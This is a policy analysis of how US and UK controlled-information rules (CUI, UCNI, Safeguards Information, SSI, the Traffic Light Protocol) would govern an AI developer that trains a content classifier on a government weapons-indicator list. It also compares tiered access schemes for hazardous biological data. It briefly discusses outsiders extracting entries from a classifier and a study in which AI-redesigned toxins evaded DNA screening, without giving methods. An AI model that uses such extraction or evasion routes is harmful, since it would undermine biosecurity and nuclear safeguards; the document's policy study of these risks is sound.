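Sensitive Security Information, a transport security category, functions most like an indicator list. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the Coast Guard administer it under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023). It includes the criteria for selecting passengers for screening, the fictional threat images used to test X-ray operators, and performance data from screening equipment. An AI developer's equivalents would be the indicators, the synthetic test prompts and the content classifier's error rates. If similar rules had covered the nuclear content classifier, Anthropic would have needed permission to publish the classifier's detection rate.

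The "covered persons" who must protect this information include airlines, airports, ports, reservation systems and anyone who receives it because they need it for approved transport security work. A developer that accepted a list of airport screening indicators would therefore take on the same legal duties.

Some editions of these rules predate changes to the penalties. The Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) raised the maximum for a UCNI violation to $337,966. According to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the White House budget office cancelled that year's increases for every executive agency because a government shutdown had left a gap in the price data.

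| | CUI Basic | UCNI | Safeguards Information | Sensitive Security Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Order 13556 and 32 CFR Part 2002, plus a law, regulation or policy that permits control | Atomic Energy Act, section 148; 10 CFR Part 1017 | Atomic Energy Act, section 147; 10 CFR Part 73 | 49 U.S.C. 114; 49 CFR Part 1520 |
| Who may have access | Anyone whose access furthers a lawful government purpose | People in eligible groups who need it for government-authorised work | People with an established need to know who pass the checks below | Covered persons with a need to know |
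| Background check | None | None for routine access | FBI criminal records check and evidence of trustworthiness | Only if TSA or the Coast Guard asks for one |
| Storage | In the holder's direct control or behind at least one physical barrier | Locked cabinet, drawer or similar | Locked security container | Locked desk, cabinet or room |
| Penalty for disclosure | None in the CUI rules; depends on the agreement and the underlying law | Up to $337,966 per violation; possible prosecution | Up to $372,240 per violation per day; possible prosecution | Civil penalty; possible order to retrieve the information |

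### What triggers control

Rules like these can define controlled information by the kind of document or by the harm its release could cause. Safeguards Information is defined mostly by kind of document, which makes the category easy to apply. A guard can recognise an alarm layout without working out how a saboteur would use it. But the category extends to new kinds of material only if the NRC decides that their release would make theft or sabotage significantly more likely.

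Information counts as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) only if its subject is on the approved list and an official judges that releasing it could cause harm. The harm requirement guards against frivolous markings but depends on competent judgement, so the Energy Department trains and tests its reviewing officials and retests them at least every three years. The department must also report each quarter on any information it has newly designated as UCNI and explain how it is protecting only the minimum necessary.

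A test of harm is difficult to apply to an indicator list one entry at a time, so officials would have to consider the list as a whole. A single indicator might hardly help a bomb-maker, but two hundred would show which parts of the public literature worry the experts. Under the Safeguards Information rules, whoever releases a document from control must take care that readers cannot combine it with other unprotected information to reveal something that still needs protection. The same check would be useful when an agency writes a list and decides what to leave out.

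### Duties by law and duties by contract

Suppose an engineer at an AI company posts ten entries from a government list on a public forum. If the list is CUI Basic and the company signed an agreement, the company has to report the incident. The agency can stop sharing or pursue whatever remedies the agreement allows, but the CUI rules impose no fine on the engineer or the company. If there was no agreement, the company was only strongly encouraged to protect the list.

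If the list is UCNI, the engineer and possibly the company face civil penalties and perhaps prosecution, regardless of their contract. The rules apply to anyone who has or had authorised access, and to anyone who obtains the information without authorisation. Similarly, any person who produces, receives or acquires Safeguards Information must protect it, "whether or not a licensee", according to the text on FindLaw.

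If the partnership between NNSA and Anthropic ended, contractual duties might end too, depending on the contract's terms. Statutory duties would continue for as long as the information kept its controlled status, because they still bind people who had authorised access in the past.

The Code of Federal Regulations also gives the energy secretary a power over UCNI that seems well suited to AI products. If a person's act or omission creates a risk of disclosure without breaking any rule, the secretary can order that person to correct it and can seek a penalty if they disobey. For example, if outsiders found a way to extract entries from a content classifier, the secretary could order the developer to fix it even if its staff had followed every security rule. Under CUI Basic, the agency would have to rely on its agreement with the developer or on the developer's goodwill.

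An agency may have reason to choose a category with lighter penalties, because developers can refuse an indicator list. Their lawyers may advise them to refuse if each mistake could cost a third of a million dollars. Some mistakes would be hard to foresee, because a negligent transfer of UCNI counts as unauthorised dissemination, and no court appears to have considered whether a chatbot's answer could be such a transfer. A contract with modest obligations might persuade five developers to accept a list when a statute would persuade only one. The better arrangement depends on how much damage a leak would do, which the agency can judge better than the developers can.

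### How control ends

Under CUI rules, agencies should end control as soon as practicable and, where feasible, mark documents with a date or event that ends it. Any holder must be able to verify the event. NNSA could, for instance, release a list from control five years after its date. Ending control does not authorise publication, which is a separate decision.

Under the older categories, control mostly ends when an official decides that the information no longer qualifies. For UCNI, a reviewing official crosses out the markings and signs a new one. TSA or the Coast Guard must decide in writing. The NRC limits the decision to itself, its delegates and whoever originally designated the information. One automatic exception shows how precise an expiry rule can be. Shipment schedules for nuclear material stop being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment in a series.

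An indicator list has no such natural end. The underlying physics will be the same in thirty years, and a detail that reveals an expert's judgement today will probably still reveal it then. Users' wording will change faster, so a company may have to keep guarding the list long after it stops improving the product.

The CUI and UCNI rules may treat leaks differently. Under the CUI rules, unauthorised disclosure does not end control, so a company would have to keep protecting its copy of a list that anyone could read online. Under the UCNI rules, an official may not control a document that people can find with readily available search methods, and the provision makes no exception for leaked documents. If it applies to them, someone who extracted a list from a product and posted it widely enough could end its protection as UCNI, although officials would presumably resist that reading.

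### OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and the Traffic Light Protocol

Since 2014, the United Kingdom has used a simpler system with three classifications, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Almost everything that civil servants write is OFFICIAL by default. Material at this lowest level that needs more care is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, and the sender can add instructions about who may read it and how to handle it. Readers do not normally need national security vetting, so in practice the marking works much like CUI, even though OFFICIAL is formally a classification.

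A British agency can restrict a list about an unfamiliar danger more freely than an American one, because it does not first have to find a statute that mentions the subject. But the OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE marking has little legal force of its own, so an AI company that receives a marked list is bound mainly by its contract or by a duty of confidence. The Official Secrets Act 1989 can apply to some damaging disclosures, but whether it does depends on what the information is and how the person came to have it, not on the marking.

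The Traffic Light Protocol has no legal force. British officials devised it in the early 2000s so that companies and governments could exchange warnings about threats to infrastructure, and FIRST, an international association of computer security teams, now maintains it. The sender attaches a label that sets how widely the information may be shared. RED information is for the individual recipients only. AMBER+STRICT information may circulate within the recipient's organisation among those who need to know it, and AMBER information may also go to the organisation's clients on the same basis. GREEN information may go to the wider security community, and CLEAR information to anyone. A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender.

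The protocol works because its users want to keep receiving warnings, which may stop if they ignore the labels. This suits a community whose members meet regularly and can usually find out who leaked information. The labels are also easier to learn than the federal registry, and they work with recipients abroad, whom American regulations generally do not bind.

But the protocol covers only who may receive the information, not how they must store or encrypt it or what they may build with it. A developer could not share an AMBER+STRICT indicator list outside its organisation, yet a content classifier trained on the list would respond to millions of users, and the protocol has no rule on whether that counts as sharing. The label is adequate for a weekly exchange of warnings about malicious software, which go out of date quickly. It would offer little protection for a long-lived list of weapons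 indicators unless the parties also signed a contract.

### Too many markings

Critics have long complained that officials mark too many documents and mark them inconsistently. The first complaint is plausible because an employee who leaves a sensitive document unmarked may be blamed for a leak, but rarely faces consequences for marking a harmless one.

The CUI programme has several measures against unnecessary marking. Under the Obama administration's order, officials who have significant doubt about whether information qualifies must leave it unmarked. The detailed rules forbid using a marking to hide negligence or embarrassment, and they count it as misuse to mark information that does not qualify. Anyone authorised to hold a document can challenge its status, anonymously if they wish. This right is less helpful for an indicator list than for most documents, because the outside scientists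 best placed to notice that an entry is harmless or mistaken have never seen the list. An AI developer's staff can read it, but they may not know enough about weapons to dispute an entry, and they have a relationship with the agency to protect.

Inconsistency is easier to demonstrate than over-marking. The order dates from 2010 and the detailed rules from 2016, but in March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) was still reminding agencies to budget for any remaining costs of moving to the programme. A company could therefore receive properly marked CUI from one office and a document with an obsolete label from another. The obsolete label no longer has any force, but the company can't safely ignore it, because the information may still qualify for control. It is difficult to establish how much over-marking remains because the public cannot inspect the documents.

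These problems are a reason to finish the transition. The earlier arrangement gave officials more room to mark information as they pleased, because it had more than a hundred labels, many without a public definition. Common rules also matter more as developers begin to receive material from several agencies. Under common rules, a safety team that gets nuclear indicators from one department and attack patterns from another can train its staff once and check in a public registry whether a marking is genuine.

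The drawback of the CUI marking is that it conveys little about danger. CUI Basic can cover a personnel file or a list of weapons indicators, and both have the same "CUI" at the top of the page. An engineer who sees those letters every day on routine contract paperwork may reasonably stop noticing them. UCNI's longer marking gives a clearer warning because it names the subject and mentions civil and criminal sanctions.

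Agencies can reduce the problem by marking each portion of a document separately, which the CUI programme encourages but does not require. On an indicator list, these markings would show engineers which entries they could discuss freely and which they had to protect. But anyone else who obtained the list would also see which entries the government considered sensitive. An agency might therefore sensibly publish the harmless entries separately and give every entry in the restricted document the same marking.

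## What the rules require inside an AI company

Suppose that an agency gives an AI developer with 500 employees a list of 200 nuclear indicators as CUI Basic, the category with the fewest handling rules of its own. Officials wrote nearly all of the rules that apply for documents and for the people and computers that hold them. These rules work fairly well until the developer turns the list into something other than a document.

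### The agreement, the staff and the machines

The developer's duties begin with an agreement, which under the Code of Federal Regulations can be a contract, licence, grant or memorandum of understanding. In September 2026 ISOO, the office that oversees the CUI programme, told agencies to put more detail into their contracts. According to Clark Hill's *New ISOO Guidance Requires Clearer Contract Direction on CUI* (2026), every contract that requires access to CUI must now include specific guidance on marking, safeguarding, training, reporting and penalties for misuse. "Training" here means training employees, so an agency that wants to cover the training of models has to add that itself.

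Next, the developer decides who may open the list. The agency might attach a DL ONLY marking that names eight people, but other employees could still learn some of what is on the list without opening it. An employee who reviews flagged conversations may see the same odd detail in a dozen of them and guess that it is on the list. An engineer who investigates why the content classifier missed a prompt may learn even more. The agency would therefore be wise to ask who will work on the classifier as well as who will read the list.

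The list is then stored on the developer's computers. An agency is not allowed to require a company to protect its own systems in the same way the agency protects government ones. For CUI Basic, the agency must normally use NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Revision 2 of the standard has 110 requirements, covering areas such as user accounts, activity logs, encryption and staff screening. As NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* explains, the requirements apply only to components that process, store or transmit CUI, or that protect such components.

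A company can therefore save a lot of money by keeping CUI on a few isolated machines. The developer can do this easily while eight people are reading a list, but once it trains a model on material containing the entries, the training cluster and its backups also come under the standard. The developer then has to control the account of every researcher who can log in.

Agencies also disagree about which edition of the standard to use and how quickly contractors should report incidents. The CUI regulation still cites the 2015 edition, the Pentagon enforces Revision 2, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, adopted Revision 3 in a January 2026 guide. GSA also wants contractors to report a suspected incident within one hour, according to the National Law Review. A government-wide contract rule proposed in 2026 would allow 72 hours.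 Under that proposal, the National Law Review reports, improper handling would not be reportable unless it led to unauthorised disclosure, modification, destruction or system access. That exemption is sensible for a misfiled document, but if an engineer trains a public chatbot on the list without permission, the company may not know for months whether the chatbot discloses any of it.

### The pause in Pentagon certification

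The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that its contractors meet the NIST standard. In the first phase, which began in November 2025, companies assess themselves. The second phase would have required many of them to pass an outside assessment from November 10, 2026. The department suspended that phase on July 13 because the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

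The pause did not remove the duty to protect information. Contractors with CUI must still assess themselves against the 110 requirements every three years and affirm their compliance annually, according to the Department of War, and the government can conduct selected assessments itself. By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the pause and that some contractors complained about inconsistent CUI markings. A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

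The pause does not directly affect a developer that holds only NNSA's list, because CMMC covers defence contracts and NNSA is part of the Energy Department. It would matter to a developer that received attack patterns from the Pentagon under a contract, because the Pentagon would then rely mainly on the company's own account of its security. Even a perfect score against the NIST standard would show only that the company protects its computers well, since none of the 110 requirements tests whether a customer can get a chatbot to reveal an entry.

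### Engineers who are not US citizens

Several rules may limit what a developer's foreign staff can see. The NOFORN marking, which restricts access to US citizens, would exclude even permanent residents. According to the National Archives' *CUI Registry*, it bars sharing the information "in any form". If a trained content classifier counts as a form of the list, permanent residents could not work on the classifier either.

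DL ONLY is more flexible, because it takes precedence over other dissemination markings and can list a Canadian engineer by name. However, it cannot override legal restrictions, including export law. Under the Commerce Department's export regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which is known as a deemed export. This rule is narrower than NOFORN because it does not treat permanent residents and refugees as foreign.

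Published information is exempt, so most individual entries on an indicator list are probably exempt. The list as a whole is unpublished, but a bare series of terms may not be detailed enough to count as technology. A worked example that explains why two details matter together is more likely to qualify as technology. These conclusions are inferences, since there appears to be no public ruling on an indicator list.

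For nuclear subjects, another regulation is more likely to apply. Part 810 of Title 10 of the federal regulations restricts help to foreign nuclear programmes, including unclassified technology for enriching uranium, reprocessing fuel and building reactors. It also treats sharing such technology with a foreign national in the United States as a transfer abroad. Nationals of many friendly countries have general permission, but Chinese nationals, for example, do not. Part 810 makes some allowance for foreign staff at licensed nuclear plants, but this doesn't apply to AI companies. Public information is exempt here too. NNSA handles applications for permission, so it could decide how Part 810 applies to its own list before sharing it.

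These limits affect many more people than the eight named readers. If controlled technology is stored on a shared training cluster, the developer has to consider the nationality of everyone who can open the files. Excluding all non-citizens as a precaution is also legally risky, because federal law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their citizenship status unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

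In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export rules to whole models. It told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials feared that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic responded by removing access for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement on June 30, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

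The dispute exposed a gap in the law that affects indicator lists, though it wasn't about them. An essay in the Harvard Law Review treats it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user. If answering counts as exporting, a developer could break export law when its chatbot reveals export-controlled indicators to a user in another country, however carefully the developer chose its staff.

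### Labelling and accidental entry

The eight readers now write test prompts, probably with help from one of the company's own models. The CUI rules let them copy the list for a lawful government purpose, but the copying equipment must either not retain the data or be wiped afterwards. The regulation's examples are printers, copiers, scanners and fax machines. A chatbot that drafts prompts may keep a log of everything the engineers type, so the developer has to switch off the log or protect it the same way as the list. The rule makes little sense for a training run, because the purpose of training is for the model to retain something.

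On March 30, 2026, ISOO issued Notice 2026-01 on using AI with classified information and CUI. Agency staff may not enter CUI into an AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments that do not meet the CUI standards. (The published sentence has "or that meet the standards", presumably a slip for "do not meet".) An NNSA specialist would violate this ban by typing controlled details into the public chatbot to test the finished content classifier. The developer's employees, whom the ban does not cover, would have to run the test and send back the results, much as Anthropic did in 2025.

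The notice also defines kinds of AI system to help agencies decide where CUI may go. An open system takes in new information and may change its behaviour as a result, like a chatbot that learns from its users. A closed system changes only when its developers or administrators modify it. ISOO also describes an asymmetric system, which draws on outside information but does not pass on what the user enters.

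These definitions are useful to an official who is worried about what happens to an uploaded document, but much less useful for an embedded list. A content classifier that the developer trains once and then freezes fits ISOO's description of a closed system because it does not learn from its users, yet millions of people may be able to query it and learn from it. ISOO gave no guidance on models that a company outside government has trained on CUI, with or without an agency's permission.

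Controlled information can also reach a developer that never asked for it. Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT, according to ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, blocked ChatGPT for its other employees at the time. The upload set off security alerts, and an internal review found that none of the files were classified. CISA said he had permission to use ChatGPT with departmental controls in place, and that his use was brief and limited.

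"For official use only" is an obsolete label, so the marking alone does not establish that the files were CUI. If they were, OpenAI would have held controlled information without any agreement covering it. The CUI rules would therefore have imposed no duty on the company, which may not have known what it had. Carl Wearn, of the security company Mimecast, told ITPro that there is often no clear way to retrieve such data.

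The imaginary developer's employees could make the same mistake more easily than a government official, because many of them use the company's models all day. An engineer who pastes ten entries into an internal assistant to tidy the formatting copies them into its logs. If the company trains on its employees' conversations, the entries may also end up in the next model's training data.

### Prompts, labels, instructions and weights

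The central legal question is whether material derived from controlled information is itself controlled. No court or agency appears to have answered this for trained models, and the security rules offer little help. *AI Governance for CMMC Level 2* (Bonnie, 2026) points out that no defence contract clause, CMMC practice or NIST requirement mentions generative AI by name.

Controls apply to the information itself, not only to the original document. The Code of Federal Regulations defines re-use as "incorporating, restating, or paraphrasing" controlled information in a newly created document, and counts it as a kind of handling, so an agreement that requires the developer to follow the CUI rules also covers re-use. The duty to protect qualifying information applies even if the new document is unmarked.

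Most test prompts are easy to classify as controlled or not. If the bakers' guild's list names rye malt with smoked pear juice, a prompt that asks how long to soak the malt in the juice restates the entry and is controlled. A prompt about sourdough contains nothing from the list. A prompt about rye malt and apple juice, written as a harmless near miss, is harder to classify. It doesn't restate the entry, but the engineer chose it because of the entry, and someone who read a hundred such prompts could work out what the engineer was avoiding.

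A label is a single word, "concerning" or "benign", and reveals nothing by itself. A reader who also has the prompt can tell which side of the experts' line it falls on, and a reader with 300 labelled prompts could reconstruct much of the list. The CUI regulation's definition of a document includes "data compilations from which information can be obtained", so the developer should probably treat the labelled set as controlled. This is an inference, because the regulation seems to have no counterpart to the compilation test in the executive order on classified information.

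Instead of training a content classifier, the developer could give a general model written instructions to flag any conversation that combines rye malt with smoked pear juice. These instructions restate the entry, so they are controlled. The system has to load them whenever it checks a conversation, so every server that runs the check is processing CUI and has to meet the NIST standard. Many of those servers may belong to a cloud company.

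Trained weights are the hardest case because they are a long series of numbers, none of which is an entry from the list. Consultants have reached opposite conclusions. TrustedSec's *Government Contractors Ultimate Guide to CUI* argues that an object manufactured from CUI is not itself CUI, although other laws may cover it. Precision Federal's *CUI Handling for Federal AI* advises readers to treat fine-tuned weights (those of a model given extra training for a particular job) as CUI when they contain CUI. Both are commercial guides with no legal force.

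TrustedSec's argument is convincing for a machine part but weaker for weights, because weights are a computer file and the CUI regulation's definition of a document includes "materials used in data processing". The argument is weaker still for UCNI, because the Energy Department's rules for that category cover materials as well as documents. A developer's lawyer could reply that the CUI definition covers only writings "over which an agency has authority", and that the weights belong to the company. The agency could answer that the definition of CUI excludes a company's own information only if that information did not come from the government.

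Precision Federal's view seems the better one, though it leaves open what it means for weights to carry content. An encrypted copy of the list still contains the list, since anyone with the key can read it. By the same reasoning, weights should be controlled if someone can recover entries from them. But their legal status would then depend on how well extraction techniques work. An unchanged content classifier could become controlled because a researcher published a better attack.

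Expert judgement is certainly controlled when it is written into a model's instructions, but it may not be when it is trained into a model's weights. Including it in the instructions also brings the customer-facing servers under the NIST standard. A developer might therefore train a content classifier to reduce its compliance burden, even where written instructions would work better or be easier to correct.

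The rules are clearer about what a product discloses. If the chatbot tells a customer what is on the list, the developer has disclosed CUI to someone with no lawful government purpose, even if the disclosure was unintentional and whatever the status of the weights. Blocking a conversation, however, reveals only that something in it looked suspicious. Guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and other agencies helped write, recommends generally giving AI output the same classification as the input data. That rule works well for a chatbot that summarises controlled files, but if the developer applied it to a content classifier trained on a controlled list, every "benign" label would be controlled and the product could hardly function.

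An agency could remove much of the doubt by telling the developer what is CUI before it shares the list. It is not allowed to add its own handling restrictions, but it decides which information to designate as CUI. It could say that the labelled prompts are CUI and the trained weights are not, or the reverse, if the category's legal basis supports that decision. ISOO's demand for more specific guidance is a good opportunity for agencies to provide this clarification.

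GSA's proposed clause on safeguarding data in large language models, revised in June 2026, would apply when such a model processes government data under certain GSA contracts, according to the National Law Review. An earlier draft defined terms such as "Data Outputs" and "Custom Development", according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Because the clause concerns AI services that the government buys, it would not cover a list that an agency gives a company to improve the company's own safeguards, but its definitions could be a starting point for an agreement that does.

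### When an engineer leaves or the partnership ends

Two years later, one of the eight readers, an engineer, resigns to join a competitor. The NIST standard requires the company to protect CUI when staff leave, so it closes the engineer's accounts and collects the laptop. The engineer may still remember twenty entries. Under CUI Basic, the agreement with the agency binds the company, so the company needs its own confidentiality agreement with each reader. If the list were UCNI, the rules would bind the engineer directly.

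If the engineer uses the remembered entries to improve the competitor's content classifier, the entries still came from an agency, and the competitor may not know that it now holds CUI. The leak might make the public safer, since a second chatbot would catch the same dangerous questions, but the agency could get that benefit without a leak by giving the competitor the list.

When the partnership ends, the agency may want the list back or ask the developer to destroy it. The CUI rules require destruction that leaves the information "unreadable, indecipherable, and irrecoverable", and refer to NIST's guidelines on wiping storage media. The joint guidance also recommends erasing drives that held AI data before anyone reuses them. The developer can return the original and wipe the laptops, labelled prompts and backups within days. Removing the list from the product may be much harder, depending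 on how the developer used it.

If the entries are in written instructions, an engineer can delete them in a minute. If they shaped a separate content classifier, the developer can delete the classifier, but the chatbot loses that safeguard until there is a replacement. If the developer used the prompts to teach its main model what to refuse, their influence is spread through the weights of the product it sells. The surest remedy is to return to a copy saved before that training and repeat everything that came later, at great expense. If the model is open-weight, other people already have copies that the developer cannot recall.

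A developer that may have to give up a list should therefore keep it out of its main model. The agency may not want the developer to destroy everything, because deleting the content classifier would make the chatbot worse at noticing the people the list was meant to catch. The agency and the developer should agree on what would be destroyed before the first training run, while the developer can still choose where the list goes.

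## Access tiers for hazardous biological data

Whether the CUI rules apply to information depends on where it came from. Biologists have been working on access rules that depend instead on how much harm the data could do. A nonprofit already applies such rules to the sensitive files from one study of AI-designed proteins, and a group of researchers has proposed a broader system for new data about dangerous viruses.

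### The protein study and what it left out

Scientists who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a specialist company. The company checks who the customer is and runs software that compares the order with the sequences of known toxins and viruses. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software no longer recognised them.

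The work began two years earlier at Microsoft with a single toxin. Two large DNA companies ran thousands of redesigned versions through their software, which failed to flag them. The team then extended the test to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins and generated about 76,000 designs, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The software recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. After the makers updated their tools, the average detection rate across the tools reached 97% for the designs that computer models rated as more likely to work like the original protein, according to the study's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

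Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful. Attempts to produce malicious proteins also seem to be very rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies, put the number of people who have tried at "close to zero". In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) concluded that updated software works against the design tools now in wide use, but they expect it to become less effective as those tools improve.

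The companies corrected the first weakness within about two weeks. The team then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what to publish, Bruce Wittmann said on Microsoft's research podcast. Some of the people it consulted thought the details were necessary for building defences, while others thought they should never be shared. The December 2024 preprint left out much of the data. Reviewers for *Science* asked for some of it, and the team put a lot of the information back into the final version and placed the rest under tiered access.

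### How IBBIS controls access

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, controls access to the data. The tiers are based on how much each item would help an attacker who could already use the public design tools. The first tier holds the redesigned sequences, which might save the attacker a little effort. The second adds a record of which designs the screening software caught, which might save quite a bit more. The third holds the code. Similarly, an AI developer's test prompts become more sensitive once someone records which ones the content classifier missed.

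Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that researchers apply by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use, and that a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS based much of the procedure on the checks DNA companies run on their customers. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and one of the study's authors, said that most applicants should succeed. They need a reason for wanting the data and either a link to a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can dispute. There appears to be no comparable procedure for a developer that wants NNSA's nuclear list.

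Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms and then receive the files from IBBIS. They have to be able to read the data, because the scheme is meant to let other scientists reproduce and extend the work. Encrypted DNA screening, by contrast, can hide a list of hazardous sequences even from the company that uses it. If a recipient posted the files online, the agreement would presumably be IBBIS's main recourse.

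The scheme allows material to be released when the risk subsides. Microsoft calls this declassification, although no government had classified the files, and its description gives no date or test for it. Moving a file to a lower tier or publishing it could be justified if screening software improved enough to catch every design in the file, or if public tools became so easy to use that the file saved nobody any effort. A committee could check for either change, whereas the physics behind a nuclear indicator will stay the same. Moving a file to a stricter tier would achieve less, because earlier recipients would already have copies.

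Wittmann and colleagues have since put the data from their follow-up study under IBBIS's control as well.

### The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels

The proposal for viruses grew out of a meeting held fifty years after the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues presented it in *Science* in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), and Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues set out the details in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to the detailed paper, however, the researchers supported data controls in general, and its authors then designed five levels to help put the idea into practice.

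The proposal assumes that what an AI model can do depends closely on the data it learned from. Some early evidence supports this. The developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain viral data out of training, and the models performed worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2's predictions improved when some of the researchers behind the proposal trained it further on the kind of data that had been left out.

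A dataset's level therefore depends on what an AI system could learn from it. Data that links a virus's genes to its behaviour generally belongs at a higher level than genetic sequences alone. In the bakers' guild example, a computer could learn little about the famous loaf from a thousand rye recipes, but it might work out the secret if each recipe came with a score for how closely the result tastes like the loaf.

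| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None required; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, activity logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or escape detection | Accredited identity, hardware keys, hidden marks in the data |
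| BDL-3 | How viruses that could infect people spread, cause illness, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural strains | Advance screening of users and the closest monitoring |

Despite the similar name, the levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would be BDL-0 and stay open, and the rules would cover only data that scientists produce in future. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that 1% of data would be restricted. The share could be far higher in virology, where some scientists work almost entirely with restricted data.

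At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would use a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop people from taking out the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. This restriction is clearer than the CUI rules, which leave developers to guess whether weights made from a controlled list are controlled too. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records in trusted research environments, but these may be hard to run at the scale AI developers need. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing examples do not include large AI training runs. Some of the other controls are not ready either. For instance, hidden marks are meant to help officials trace a leak, but they are still difficult to preserve when data is edited.

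Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The scientist leading a project would choose a level before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the more worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

The authors want rules that leave little room for personal judgement. They criticise existing US policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, yet they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They expect the board to replace the phrase with specific viral families, types of data and quantities. Without those details, two competent scientists could assign the same dataset to different levels.

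### Comparison with government controls

| | IBBIS scheme | Biosecurity Data Levels | CUI Basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The study's authors set the tiers; an expert committee reviews requests | An independent board writes the rules; scientists apply them and committees review the result | The agency that designates the information, within the categories in the federal registry |
| What is checked | Identity, affiliation and intended use | More at each level, from identity to the particular use | Whether access furthers a lawful government purpose |
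| How long control lasts | Until the risk subsides | No fixed term; the board revises its rules regularly | Until the agency ends it, or a set date or event |
| Who pays | An endowment from the study's team | Congress at first, then partly users through fees | Mostly the recipient, through its own security costs |

Who makes the decisions affects how quickly the rules can cover a new danger. An agency needs existing legal authority to use CUI, but the protein study's researchers needed none, because the files were theirs and they gave them to IBBIS voluntarily. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that bind every scientist, including those in private companies, so they need Congress to act. As a stopgap, they suggest that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, write an initial version.

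They would not leave the NIH in charge permanently, because they think an agency that funds scientists is poorly placed to police them. An agency that wrote an indicator list has a similar conflict of interest when someone asks whether an entry needs protection. IBBIS is not entirely independent either, since Alexanian helped write the study whose data it guards, and some applicants may want the data to look for faults in that study.

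IBBIS's committee can read each application, but a chatbot company with millions of customers would need a largely automatic system to check users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes tiers based on how risky a tool is and gives guidance on verifying users' identities and legitimacy. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends similar tiers for chatbots. Models would refuse one category of content to almost everyone and make another available to verified scientists with institutional oversight. Its creators found that checks based on institutional affiliation exist in neighbouring fields, but that nobody has deployed them systematically for AI biosecurity.

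The funding arrangements suit work on very different scales. IBBIS's endowment is meant to support storing and sharing one programme's files permanently. Secure environments powerful enough to train AI models would cost far more, and the paper calls for public funding of a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. A developer that accepts a CUI list normally has to pay for the required security itself, which favours large companies.

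### Objections to restricting scientific data

Access reviews slow research down. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that NIH committees can take months to consider requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have found some of the committees' decisions arbitrary. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, the form for using restricted keywords or sequences on its AI platform, says approval may take up to 30 days. A month's delay matters far more in an epidemic than in a five-year project. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this worry about the proposed levels.

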